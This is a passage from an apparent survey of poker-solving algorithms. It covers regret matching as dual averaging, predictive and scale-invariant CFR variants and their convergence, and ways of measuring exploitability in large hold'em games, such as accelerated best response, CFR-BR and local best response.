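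The two families are related because regret matching, the rule CFR applies at each information set, is a gradient method, as Waugh and Bagnell showed in 2014.

### Regret matching as a gradient method

Hedge, like regret matching, is a rule for keeping regret low. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its positive regret total $R(a)$, while Hedge plays it in proportion to $e^{\eta R(a)}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is positive. This is the softmax rule that also appears in smoothed best responses. With $N$ actions, Hedge's regret bound grows with $\sqrt{\ln N}$ and regret matching's with $\sqrt{N}$, which makes little difference in a game with three or four actions per decision.

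Dual averaging is a gradient method that Nesterov published in 2009. To minimize a cost, it keeps the average $\bar g^t$ of all the gradients so far and picks

$$x^{t+1} = \arg\min_x \left[\bar g^t\cdot x + \beta^t h(x)\right].$$

Here $h$ is a strongly convex function like the ones EGT uses for smoothing, and $\beta^t$ controls its weight. In a game, the gradient is the list of payoffs with their signs reversed, so the method maximizes the average payoff so far minus a penalty for extreme choices.

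For a single decision, Hedge is dual averaging with $h(x)=\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a)$ and $\beta^t = 1/(\eta t)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives probabilities proportional to $e^{\eta U(a)}$, where $U(a)$ is the total payoff action $a$ would have earned. Using total regrets instead of total payoffs gives the same probabilities, because the two differ by the same constant for every action, and that constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

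Regret matching is dual averaging with $h(x) = \tfrac12\sum_a x(a)^2$, using regrets in place of payoffs, and with $\beta^t = \sum_b R^+(b)/t$. To see this, ignore for a moment the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Each action's probability can then be chosen separately, and the best nonnegative choice is

$$x(a) = \frac{R^+(a)/t}{\beta^t} = \frac{R^+(a)}{\sum_b R^+(b)}.$$

These add up to one anyway, so ignoring the requirement did no harm. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the regret totals after two rounds were 1, 3 and 2. The averages are therefore 0.5, 1.5 and 1, and $\beta$ is 6/2 = 3, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, as before.

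Both equivalences are exact. In the second, $\beta^t$ is determined by the regrets rather than chosen in advance. Waugh and Bagnell need regret matching's own regret bound to show that the method converges, so the equivalence doesn't improve the convergence rate.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm's work on predictive CFR+ contains a more natural derivation, which *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* credits with linking the two traditions. The derivation builds on Blackwell's theory of approachability, in which a player tries to steer a vector of average payoffs into a target region. Here the vector lists the average regrets, and the target is the region where none is positive. The player runs a standard gradient method on a vector $\theta$ with no negative entries, treating each new list of regrets $r^t$ as the gradient, and plays in proportion to $\theta$.

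If the method works from the sum of all past gradients, as dual averaging does, then $\theta = [\eta\sum_t r^t]^+$, which is regret matching. If it moves from its latest position instead, as mirror descent does, then $\theta^{t+1} = [\theta^t+\eta r^t]^+$, which is the rule in CFR+. When $\theta$ starts at zero, the step size $\eta$ only scales $\theta$ and doesn't affect the strategy, so it needs no tuning.

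### The same pass up the tree

In a full game, Waugh and Bagnell compare CFR, with Hedge at every information set, to a smoothed best response with dilated entropy. Both start at a player's last decisions and work up the tree, applying softmax at each decision and passing the resulting value up to the previous one. The smoothed response applies softmax to the values it has just computed, whereas CFR applies it to totals stored from earlier iterations.

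The match is not quite exact. Waugh and Bagnell's pseudocode passes the expected payoff up the tree in both cases, but an exact smoothed response also subtracts the entropy term. In the earlier Kuhn example with $\mu=0.05$, subtracting this term changes the value passed up from −0.026 to −0.052.

When both players use dual averaging, each one's average gradient is the list of payoffs against the opponent's average strategy. This makes the method a smoothed version of fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the other's average past play. CFR with Hedge does the same thing at a player's last decisions, because adding up payoffs over $t$ iterations gives $t$ times the payoff against the opponent's average strategy, but the two methods differ at earlier decisions.

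Suppose player one holds the 2 in Kuhn poker and two iterations have run. In the first, player two always bluffed with the 1 and player one folded to every bet. In the second, player two never bluffed and player one always called. Player one responded wrongly both times, and the counterfactual value of checking at the start was −1/3 and then −1/6. CFR averages these values to −1/4, so its estimate includes the effect of player one's past mistakes. Dual averaging ignores player one's past strategies and recomputes the value against player two's average strategy, which bluffs with the 1 half the time. Checking is then worth −1/12 if player one calls a bet and −1/6 if player one folds, both higher than CFR's average.

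Waugh and Bagnell argue, only "in rough mathematical terms", that the two values stay close because a player with low regret can't have made many large mistakes. They conclude that CFR is roughly equivalent to smoothed fictitious play. Elsewhere they write that CFR with regret matching is dual averaging with a dilated sum of squares, but the Kuhn example shows that this can't be exactly right when a player has several decisions in a row.

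They also suggest why CFR does so much better than its bound. The corners that slow gradient methods down come from an opponent who jumps between best responses. In CFR, the opponent is another regret minimizer whose strategy usually changes more gradually, so each player may be smoothing the other's problem. They cite CFR-BR as evidence. In that algorithm, one player uses CFR and the other always plays a best response, and progress is more erratic and closer to the theoretical rate. The explanation is reasonable, but they don't prove it.

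### Simplicity and sampling

Waugh and Bagnell attribute CFR's wider adoption to its simplicity and to sampling. Kroer and colleagues agree about simplicity, saying that first-order methods were complicated to implement for these games, and they add that researchers had spent more than a decade improving CFR. This evidence is mostly testimony from people who had built both, but the endgame experiment is consistent with their account. CFR+ needed about half as many gradients as the best version of EGT, so EGT was slower, though not hopelessly so, as well as harder to implement.

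Waugh and Bagnell call sampling the primary reason EGT fell out of favor. EGT needs exact gradients, and computing them requires going through the whole game. A regret minimizer can instead sample one of the opponent's plans and use only the payoffs against that plan. In a matrix game with $n$ choices per player, this replaces about $n^2$ multiplications with reading one column of $n$ numbers.

Sampling a player's actions adds little to that player's average regret. If payoffs range over one unit, it adds at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$ to total regret over $T$ iterations, with probability $1-\delta$. For a million iterations and 95% probability, this bound is about 1,224, or 0.0012 per iteration. If the payoffs are whole numbers, the sampled regrets are too, so the program can avoid slower arithmetic with fractions.

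EGT cannot cope with sampling, but some other gradient methods can. Waugh and Bagnell mention stochastic mirror-prox, a 2011 method whose error falls like $L/T + \sigma/\sqrt T$, where $L$ depends on the size of the payoffs and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradients. Unless the noise disappears, the second term still falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so Waugh and Bagnell overstate the result in their introduction when they describe the method as reaching a $1/T$ rate while sampling. They also doubt that it would work well with the sampling schemes in use, which save computation by accepting a lot of noise.

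Sampling explains CFR's early lead well, because the 2007 results depended on it. It can't explain the later results, because Cepheus ran CFR+ on the full tree without sampling, and none of the methods in the endgame comparison used sampling either.

### Payoffs of very different sizes

Regret matching also adjusts automatically to the size of the payoffs. The table shows what happens to the rock-paper-scissors player with regret totals of 1, 3 and 2 if every payoff is ten times smaller or larger.

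| Payoffs | Regret totals | Regret matching plays | Hedge with η = 1 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 17%, 50%, 33% | 30%, 37%, 33% |
| Original | 1, 3, 2 | 17%, 50%, 33% | 9%, 67%, 24% |
| Ten times | 10, 30, 20 | 17%, 50%, 33% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

Hedge's strategy barely changes with its regrets in the first case and changes too sharply in the last. In a matrix game, one could tune $\eta$ to fit. But in a poker tree, pot sizes and the weights on counterfactual values vary widely, so the regrets at one information set may be thousands of times larger than at another, and no single learning rate suits them all. EGT also needs some tuning, such as the smoothing set by hand in the endgame tests.

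Chakrabarti and coauthors proposed in 2024 that this insensitivity to scale makes the regret-matching family fast. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, by Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, tests the idea by giving a gradient method the same property. Their adaptive optimistic gradient descent uses the last payoffs to forecast the next ones and reduces its step size as its squared forecast errors add up. Multiplying all payoffs by ten makes the gradients ten times larger, and the step size shrinks to compensate.

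They tested it on one matrix game and five small sequential games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. It mostly did about as well as the regret-matching methods, whereas ordinary gradient descent had not. They conclude that little about predictive CFR+ is special apart from its automatic step size.

This is good evidence for the scale explanation, but the program ran a separate copy of gradient descent at each information set, just as CFR does with regret matching. The experiment therefore shows that regret matching can be replaced inside CFR. It doesn't show that a method that works on the whole tree at once, like EGT, would catch up if it had better steps. The experiment also included no hold'em subgames.

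### A game that slows prediction down

Regret matching's automatic step size depends on the regret totals. Suppose a player has two actions, each with a total of 10, and the next regrets are +1 and −1. The probabilities change from 50/50 to 55/45. If both totals had been 1, the player would have switched entirely to the first action. Large totals keep the strategy steady, so it would be a problem if they shrank.

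In CFR+ they can't, in the sense that the length of the totals vector never decreases, because new regrets are always at right angles to it. Predictive CFR+ breaks this rule. Let $Q$ be the stored totals and $g$ the latest regrets. The player chooses a strategy in proportion to $Q+g$, so the next regrets $g'$ are at right angles to $Q+g$ rather than to $Q$. It follows that $Q\cdot g' = -g\cdot g'$. Leaving aside the cut-off at zero,

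$$\|Q+g'\|^2 - \|Q\|^2 = \|g'\|^2 - 2\,g\cdot g'.$$

If the forecast was about right, $g'$ is close to $g$ and the change is negative. Good forecasts therefore shrink the totals, and smaller totals make the strategy change more abruptly.

Farina and coauthors showed in 2023 that this can do real damage, using a game with only three choices per player:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&-3\\0&3&-4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

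The game has an ordinary equilibrium, in which player one plays the rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, player two plays the columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4, and the value is 1/4. But when both players use the predictive rule and update at the same time, the error of their average strategies falls only like $1/\sqrt T$ in numerical runs. As one player's regret vector shrinks, that player's strategy starts to change abruptly, which makes the opponent's forecasts unreliable. The individual strategies don't converge.

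Zhang and coauthors suggest that this might partly explain why predictive CFR+ does worse on poker than on other games. That explanation is speculative, because the poker experiments updated the players in turn, and the predictive rule appears to converge in numerical runs on this matrix when updates alternate that way.

### Regrets that never shrink

Their own algorithm, IREG-PRM+, keeps the forecasts but doesn't let the regret vector get shorter. In each round, both players go through the following steps:

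1. Form a provisional strategy in proportion to the stored totals, and compute the payoffs $m$ against the opponent's provisional strategy.
2. Add $m$ to the totals, then subtract the same number from every entry, chosen so that the positive part of the vector is exactly as long as before. Play in proportion to the positive part.
3. Compute the actual payoffs $u$. Add only the forecast error $u-m$, minus its average under the strategy just played, and set negative totals to zero.

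For example, if the totals are 3 and 4, a vector of length 5, and the forecast payoffs are 2 and 0, adding them gives 5 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each brings the length back to 5 and leaves 4 and 3, so the player chooses the first action with probability 4/7. If the forecast is exactly right, 4 and 3 become the new totals. If the second action instead pays 0.7, the errors are 0 and 0.7, which average 0.3 under the player's strategy, and the totals become 3.7 and 3.4, a vector of length about 5.02. Predictive CFR+ adds ordinary regrets to the old totals instead, so with the same strategy, a perfect forecast would have shortened the vector to 4.8.

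The $1/T$ rate follows from comparing two quantities. Let $P^2$ be the sum, over all rounds and both players, of the squared distance between provisional and final strategies. A player's forecast is wrong only to the extent that the opponent's strategy moved, so forecast errors add at most a multiple of $P$ to the regrets. The final strategy also does better against the forecast than the stored totals give it credit for, and this lowers the regrets by at least a multiple of $P^2$. The two players' total regrets therefore add up to at most

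$$a + bP - cP^2 \le a+\frac{b^2}{4c},$$

for constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ that depend on the game but not on $T$. Dividing by $T$ gives the rate. The constant $c$ is proportional to the length of the regret vectors, so the argument would fail if they could shrink toward zero.

For CFR, the $1/T$ result also requires an equilibrium that reaches every information set. The players' regrets at their information sets have a nonnegative sum only if we weight each one by the probability that a player's equilibrium strategy leads there. An information set that the equilibrium never reaches has a weight of zero, so the sum doesn't limit the regret there.

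A fully mixed equilibrium, which gives every action a positive probability, is sufficient for the condition but not necessary. Kuhn poker has no fully mixed equilibrium, because player one never bets with the 2, yet it satisfies the condition. Even when the condition holds, the constants depend on the smallest weight, which could be tiny in a large game.

In the same experiments as before, no algorithm was best on every game. The new rule performed roughly as well as predictive CFR+, and its simultaneous version appeared to converge without averaging, unlike the simultaneous version of predictive CFR+. The calculation in step 2 makes each iteration slower, and the provisional strategies double the number of payoff evaluations.

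### Halving the forecast

Practical solvers update the players' strategies in turn, while most of this theory assumes simultaneous updates. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) points out that the alternating version of the predictive rule has no general convergence guarantee, even for matrix games. Yet this version is among the fastest methods in practice and computes the equilibria in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess.

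They get a guarantee by adding only half of the latest regrets as a forecast. The strategy is then proportional to $Q+\tfrac12 g$, and the same calculation as before gives

$$\|Q+g'\|^2-\|Q\|^2 = \|g'\|^2-g\cdot g' \ge \tfrac12\|g'\|^2-\tfrac12\|g\|^2.$$

The regret vector can still shrink, but its squared length minus half the squared length of the latest change never decreases, which limits the total harm from shrinking. In matrix games with alternating updates, the average strategies converge at a rate of $1/T$ and the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium. One half is the only fixed multiplier for which this style of proof works against every sequence of payoffs, but others may still work when two such players face each other.

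The order of updates can determine whether the current strategies converge. Nguyen and colleagues add a fourth, clearly inferior option to rock-paper-scissors, only to push the players away from the uniform strategy at the start. The half-forecast rule reaches the equilibrium with alternating updates, but with simultaneous updates the gap between the two best-response payoffs never settles below $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58.

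They then tested six CFR variants on 15 sequential games, measuring how long each took to reach three levels of exploitability. The half-forecast method was fastest or tied for fastest in 14 of the 33 usable comparisons, while the version of CFR with nonshrinking regrets was never fastest. As in earlier work, a discounted method was fastest on the no-limit hold'em subgames, so the rules with the best new guarantees are still not the best for poker. The paper's guarantees also cover only matrix games, not the sequential games tested.

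### Doing without the average

A solver that can use its latest strategy doesn't have to store an average, which roughly halves the memory it needs. Cepheus used its latest strategy without any theory to support doing so. Waugh and Bagnell had noted that results from convex optimization would justify using the latest strategy for a player facing a best-responding opponent, as in CFR-BR, if the step sizes shrink like $1/\sqrt t$.

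Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, explain why IREG-PRM+ does well without averaging in matrix games. The length of each regret vector never falls, and they prove that it also stays below a fixed limit. It must therefore level off, and the step size levels off with it. Near a unique equilibrium, each round then acts on the remaining error almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix. Components of the error shrink by a factor of

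$$\sqrt{1-q+q^2},\qquad q=(\eta\sigma)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the final step size and $\sigma$ is a singular value of the payoff matrix, after subtracting the game's value and keeping only the actions that the equilibrium uses. The slowest component sets the overall speed. The error shrinks as long as $\eta\sigma$ is below 1 for every component, and at best it falls by 13% per round.

Li and Huang ran the algorithm on 216 random matrix games. The final step size was small enough in all 184 games where they could measure it, and the predicted speed typically matched the observed one almost exactly. They have not proved that the step size always ends up small enough. In Kuhn poker, written out as a matrix of complete plans, the error was multiplied by 0.950 each round, so it halved about every 14 rounds. In four-card Goofspiel, the factor was 0.990, and the error halved about every 67 rounds.

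*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, from November 2026, extends the analysis to a version that uses the previous payoffs as its forecast, so it needs half as many payoff evaluations. At best, its error halves every two rounds. The limit on $\eta\sigma$ is stricter, at $1/\sqrt3$ for simultaneous updates and 2/3 for alternating ones. In random games, with the step size it set automatically, the algorithm typically converged at 72% of the speed, on a logarithmic scale, of a gradient method with a hand-tuned step size.

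These speeds are for matrix games, and convergence can be far slower in sequential games. Li and Huang measured a version of CFR directly on game trees. The slowest component they counted shrank by 13% per iteration in Kuhn poker, but by only 0.001%, the smallest amount they could measure, in a version of Leduc hold'em with five ranks. At that speed, halving the error takes about 69,000 iterations, more than forty times as many as Cepheus ran.

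## How is exploitability measured in games too large to search?

Most of the accuracy figures so far are for the game that the solver solved, which for a hold'em program was usually an abstraction. Exploitability inside an abstraction is easy to compute, because a program that can solve the small game can also find a best response in it with one pass up the tree. That best response can use only the abstraction's merged hands and few bets, but a real opponent has no such limits. The ten-bucket strategy of 2007 was exploitable for 2.2 mbb/g inside its abstraction, but in full limit hold'em, a strategy from an abstraction of the same design is exploitable for about 300 mbb/g.

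Nobody could measure the second number until 2011. A conventional best-response calculation visits every state once. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> states, so the calculation would take about ten years at three billion states per second.

### A best response in a day

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to about a day without approximating anything.

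Most of the saving came from walking through the public tree, which contains only the bets and public cards that an onlooker would see. In Kuhn poker, this tree has four decision points and five endings, compared with 24 and 30 in the full tree. The conventional method instead follows the game as the best responder sees it. At each information set, it looks up how likely the opponent is to have played this way with each possible hand. Those probabilities don't depend on the best responder's hand, so the program repeats the same lookups for up to 1,326 hands.

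As the program moves down the game tree, it carries a list of the probabilities that the opponent would have played this way with each possible hand. On the way back up, it returns a list with one value for each of the best responder's hands. Where the best responder acts, the program takes the highest value for each hand separately. Where the opponent acts or the dealer turns up a card, the program adds the lists together. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

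They also sped up the showdowns. On the river, each player can hold any of 1,081 two-card hands from the 47 unseen cards, so comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million steps. Sorting the hands by strength makes most of those comparisons unnecessary. For example, suppose each player holds one card from a deck numbered 1 to 5 and the higher card wins one unit. The second column gives the probability that the opponent would have played this way with each card.

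| Best responder's card | Opponent's probability with that card | Total for lower cards | Total for higher cards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

The value is the total for lower cards minus the total for higher cards, and the program later multiplies this value by the probability of each deal. Comparing the cards pair by pair would take 20 steps, but going down the sorted list takes five because moving to the next card changes each total by one entry.

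Hold'em needs a correction because hands have two cards and two hands can share a card. A player with the ace and king of spades knows that the opponent has neither. The program therefore subtracts the weight of all opposing hands containing the ace and of all those containing the king. This subtracts the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds its weight back once. The method made evaluating showdowns 7.7 times faster.

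Merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits made the public tree 21.5 times smaller, provided that the strategy under test treats such hands alike. Finally, the program split the work after the first betting round. Seven betting sequences and 1,755 distinct flops give 12,285 parts for each seat. Each part took about four and a half minutes, so the parts for both seats took 76 days of processor time in total. On 72 processors, the whole calculation took just over a day.

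### The programs of 2010

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven entries from the 2010 limit event, with help from the programs' developers. The table compares these results with the placings that the University of Alberta published.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, runoff version | 135 | −3 | Third in the runoff |
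| Hyperborean, bankroll version | 141 | −1 | Second in the bankroll event |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 | Second in the runoff |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – | First in the runoff |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 | Outside the top three |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 | First in the bankroll event |
| Little.Rock | 422 | −77 | Outside the top three |

Both winners were more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO wasn't designed for low exploitability. It always chose the same action in the same situation, which made it predictable but helped it against weak programs. Rockhopper's narrow wins over Hyperborean and GGValuta didn't show how differently the three would do against a perfect opponent.

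All seven were less exploitable than a strategy of folding every hand, which loses 750 mbb/g, and much less exploitable than always calling (1,163) or always raising (3,698). But professionals use 50 mbb/g as a target for a strong player's winnings, so even Hyperborean, at 135 mbb/g, was far from equilibrium. An opponent would probably need to know its whole strategy in advance to win that much from it.

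The measurements also eased the worry about abstraction pathologies, in which a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of building card abstractions for limit hold'em, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four. Alberta's entries had also become steadily less exploitable over four years. Teams had been right to expect that solving larger games would help, although theory didn't guarantee it.

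### When more solving makes a strategy worse

As CFR ran for longer, exploitability inside the abstraction kept falling, but exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting, because the strategy is trained on the abstract game instead of the full game it is meant for.

The variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with scissors is worth two units shows how this happens. Suppose the abstraction gives both players only rock and paper. CFR starts with an even mix of the two. Paper does better, so CFR always plays paper from the second iteration on.

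| Iterations | Paper in the average strategy | Exploitability in the abstraction | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 2 |

The solver makes steady progress inside the abstraction, but each iteration makes its strategy more vulnerable to scissors in the full game, because the training opponent can never throw scissors. This effect is milder in poker because the early iterations also correct many real mistakes.

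Johanson and colleagues also solved an abstraction after raising the winner's payoffs by 4%, then measured the resulting strategy in the ordinary game. It was exploitable for 261 mbb/g, compared with 267 mbb/g for the equilibrium of the unmodified abstraction. The difference is small, but it means that an abstract game's equilibrium isn't necessarily the least exploitable strategy the abstraction can express.

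### CFR-BR: the best strategy an abstraction can express

Like abstraction pathologies, overfitting disappears if only one player uses the abstraction. But in limit hold'em, storing the regret totals for an opponent who distinguishes every hand would take 140 terabytes.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, avoided storing the opponent's regrets. In their algorithm, CFR-BR, the abstracted player uses CFR while the opponent plays a best response in every iteration, so the opponent never has positive regret. CFR also drives the abstracted player's average regret toward zero, so that player's average strategy approaches the least exploitable one that the abstraction allows.

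The player's latest strategy is usually good too. If the player's average regret is ε and the game's value is $v$, the player's average payoff over all iterations is at least $v-\varepsilon$. The payoff in any single iteration is at most $v$, because the opponent always replies perfectly, so at most one iteration in ten can fall more than 10ε below $v$. Stopping at a random iteration therefore gives a strategy within 10ε of the best with at least 90% probability, and the program needn't store an average strategy.

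Computing a full best response in every iteration would still take 76 days of processor time. The practical version divides the game into a trunk (the early rounds) and the many subgames that follow. In each iteration, it deals one random set of public cards, computes a best response in the subgames those cards lead to, and then discards that response. In the trunk, the opponent uses CFR. With a trunk of two betting rounds, the opponent needs about one gigabyte of memory on a 48-core computer. The guarantee for the latest strategy no longer holds, but in tests that strategy did almost as well as the average strategy.

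Before turning to full limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues checked the method on a two-round version small enough to leave one player's hands unabstracted. With a five-bucket abstraction, ordinary CFR produced a strategy exploitable for 144 mbb/g. CFR against an unabstracted opponent and CFR-BR both produced strategies exploitable for 81 mbb/g.

| Abstraction | Information sets | CFR (mbb/g) | CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
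|---|---|---|---|
| 2 buckets per round | 96,056 | – | 218 |
| 3 buckets per round | 476,934 | – | 176 |
| 10 buckets per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets, earlier rounds forgotten | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean's in 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

The two abstractions with 57 million information sets also show how large the overfitting was. With ten buckets, the exploitability of CFR's strategy fell to 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes, then drifted up to 305. With 9,000 buckets, it fell to 241 within an hour and ended at 289. Stopping CFR at the right time would have reduced exploitability a little, but CFR-BR reduced it far more. CFR-BR's strategy from the 9,000-bucket abstraction was less exploitable than Hyperborean's 2011 strategy, from an abstraction a hundred times larger. Even CFR-BR's two-bucket strategy, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, was less exploitable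 than five of the seven programs from 2010.

CFR-BR also tests an abstraction more fairly, because it measures the best strategy the abstraction allows rather than whichever equilibrium the solver finds. Three ten-bucket abstractions of the same size, built with different measures of hand strength, differed by 20 mbb/g.

The less exploitable CFR-BR strategies won less, however. In direct matches, they lost about 25 mbb/g to the ordinary CFR strategy when both used the same ten-bucket abstraction, and about 18 mbb/g when both used 9,000 buckets. They also did worse than the CFR strategies against the 2011 Hyperborean program. Protection against moves that typical opponents don't find had reduced their winnings against those opponents.

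### Local best response for no-limit hold'em

None of this works for no-limit hold'em, because players can choose among so many bets that the public tree alone is far too large. Lisý and Bowling therefore estimated a lower bound on exploitability in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Their method, local best response (LBR), plays ordinary hands against a program whose strategy it can access.

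LBR keeps track of the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible hands, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action the program takes. To choose its own action, it looks one move ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount LBR must add to call, and $w$ its chance of having the better hand at the end. Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth

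$$wP-(1-w)c.$$

For a bet or raise of $b$ more, LBR looks up which hands the program would fold. If $f$ is the probability of a fold and $w'$ is LBR's chance of beating the hands that remain, the bet is worth

$$fP+(1-f)\left[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\right].$$

Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and LBR can beat only the weakest 20% of the program's hands. Checking is worth 2. If the program folds the weakest 70% of its hands to a bet of 10, LBR can't win when called, but the bet is still worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so LBR bluffs. If the program folded only half its hands, the bluff would be worth 0 and LBR would check.

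The assumption about future betting is crude, but LBR still plays by the rules and sees only its own cards, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on how much the program can lose on average, apart from sampling error due to the luck of the cards, which shrinks with more hands.

How close LBR's lower bound comes to the true exploitability depends on when LBR may bet. Against an opponent who always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait for the last card and then go all-in with every hand that is more likely than not to win. Half of all hands qualify, and they win three times in four, so the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds, it won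 49.

They then tested two of Alberta's earlier entries and the programs that came second and third in 2016, Slumbot and Act1. All four used abstractions. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g.

| Bets open to LBR | Rounds in which it could use them | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only folding and calling | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
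| Pot-sized and all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,000 mbb/g to LBR in at least one setting, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The margins in matches among the top three programs of 2016 were all below 24 mbb/g, so the competition had been ranking programs by differences less than a hundredth of their distance from equilibrium. Act1 was the hardest for LBR to exploit, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

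Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* attributes these losses to the translation of unfamiliar bets. Lisý and Bowling's figures suggest that card abstraction caused more of the loss. Nearly all the programs' abstractions included pot-sized and all-in bets, which therefore needed no translation. When limited to these bets, LBR still won about 4,000 mbb/g from three of the four programs. LBR won 4,789 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014 using only the bets in that program's abstraction, slightly more than it won with 56 bet sizes.

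### When the attack fails

Lisý and Bowling also tested a very large strategy that distinguished every hand but used only pot-sized and all-in bets. LBR, limited to the same bets, lost 536 mbb/g to it. The game with only those bets was small enough to compute an exact best response, which won 90 mbb/g, so the strategy had weaknesses that LBR missed.

When LBR could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb/g from the same strategy, because the program now had to translate unfamiliar sizes into ones it knew. With only a few unfamiliar sizes, LBR still won 1,849. Choosing the translation at random reduced the program's loss with 56 sizes to about 1,981, still far more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

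LBR lost more than 350 mbb/g in a variety of settings to DeepStack, a program that computes its strategy during play, as *DeepStack* (2017) reports. DeepStack therefore lacks the glaring weaknesses of the four abstraction-based programs, at least the kind LBR can find. The paper says that DeepStack may be much less exploitable, or that finding its weaknesses may take a deeper search. LBR did even worse against ReBeL, a later program that also computes during play, losing 881 mbb/g according to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). This does not show that ReBeL is closer to equilibrium than DeepStack, because once LBR is losing, the size of its loss depends on its own mistakes as well as on the program's strength. The ReBeL team measured actual exploitability in smaller games, including versions of Liar's Dice.

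### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Once a program's strategy is fixed, learning to beat it is a single-player problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces LBR's poker-specific rule with a search several moves deep, guided by a trained neural network. The search samples the opponent's hidden cards from their exact probabilities given the opponent's strategy. The method also works in games other than poker and, like LBR, gives a lower bound on exploitability.

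In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, the trained networks measured between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. Timbers and colleagues also compared their method with LBR on three simple strategies in hold'em. The table shows their figures converted to mbb/g and averaged over the two seats.

| Strategy | Learned response | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 | 750 | 750 |
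| Always call | 805 | 1,155 | 1,165 |
| Random actions | 4,355 | 2,845 | 4,400 |

LBR assumes that the opponent will call for the rest of the hand, so it does best when that is true. Against random play, looking further ahead helps. The paper's text describes the game as no-limit with a few bet sizes, but the table's caption describes it as limit. The caption is probably right, because the exact exploitability of always calling matches the 1,163 mbb/g that Johanson and colleagues found in limit hold'em. If so, the table is weak evidence about no-limit play.

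A failed learned attack, like a failed LBR attack, does not prove that a program is hard to exploit. In chess, the learned attack beat a version of the AlphaZero program from early in its training but not versions trained for longer. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions by chance, and so had no wins to learn from. In Go, the same method beat a strong AlphaZero-style program by steering games toward positions whose final score the program misjudged.

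Training also takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. In Leduc hold'em, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds and the learned one takes 150 seconds, so the method makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible. *OpenHoldem* offers both LBR and a learned response for testing no-limit programs.

Another approach trains one network to estimate the value of positions and reuses it against any opponent. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes such a method, which searches a few moves ahead and assumes sound play after that. In Leduc hold'em, it did about as well as LBR when it searched one move ahead and better when it searched further. Searching further can give worse results, though, if exploiting a small early mistake steers play away from a part of the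 game where the opponent makes a much bigger one. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) also used the opponent's actual strategy beyond the search's depth limit, which more than doubled the winnings from opponents whose mistakes came that late.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LBR to test new no-limit strategies. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) applies it to a strategy that took four days to train on a graphics processor. Each test took about 12 hours of processor time, a tenth of the time needed for a match against Slumbot. LBR could use only pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds, the same setting in which it had lost to a strategy with known weaknesses.

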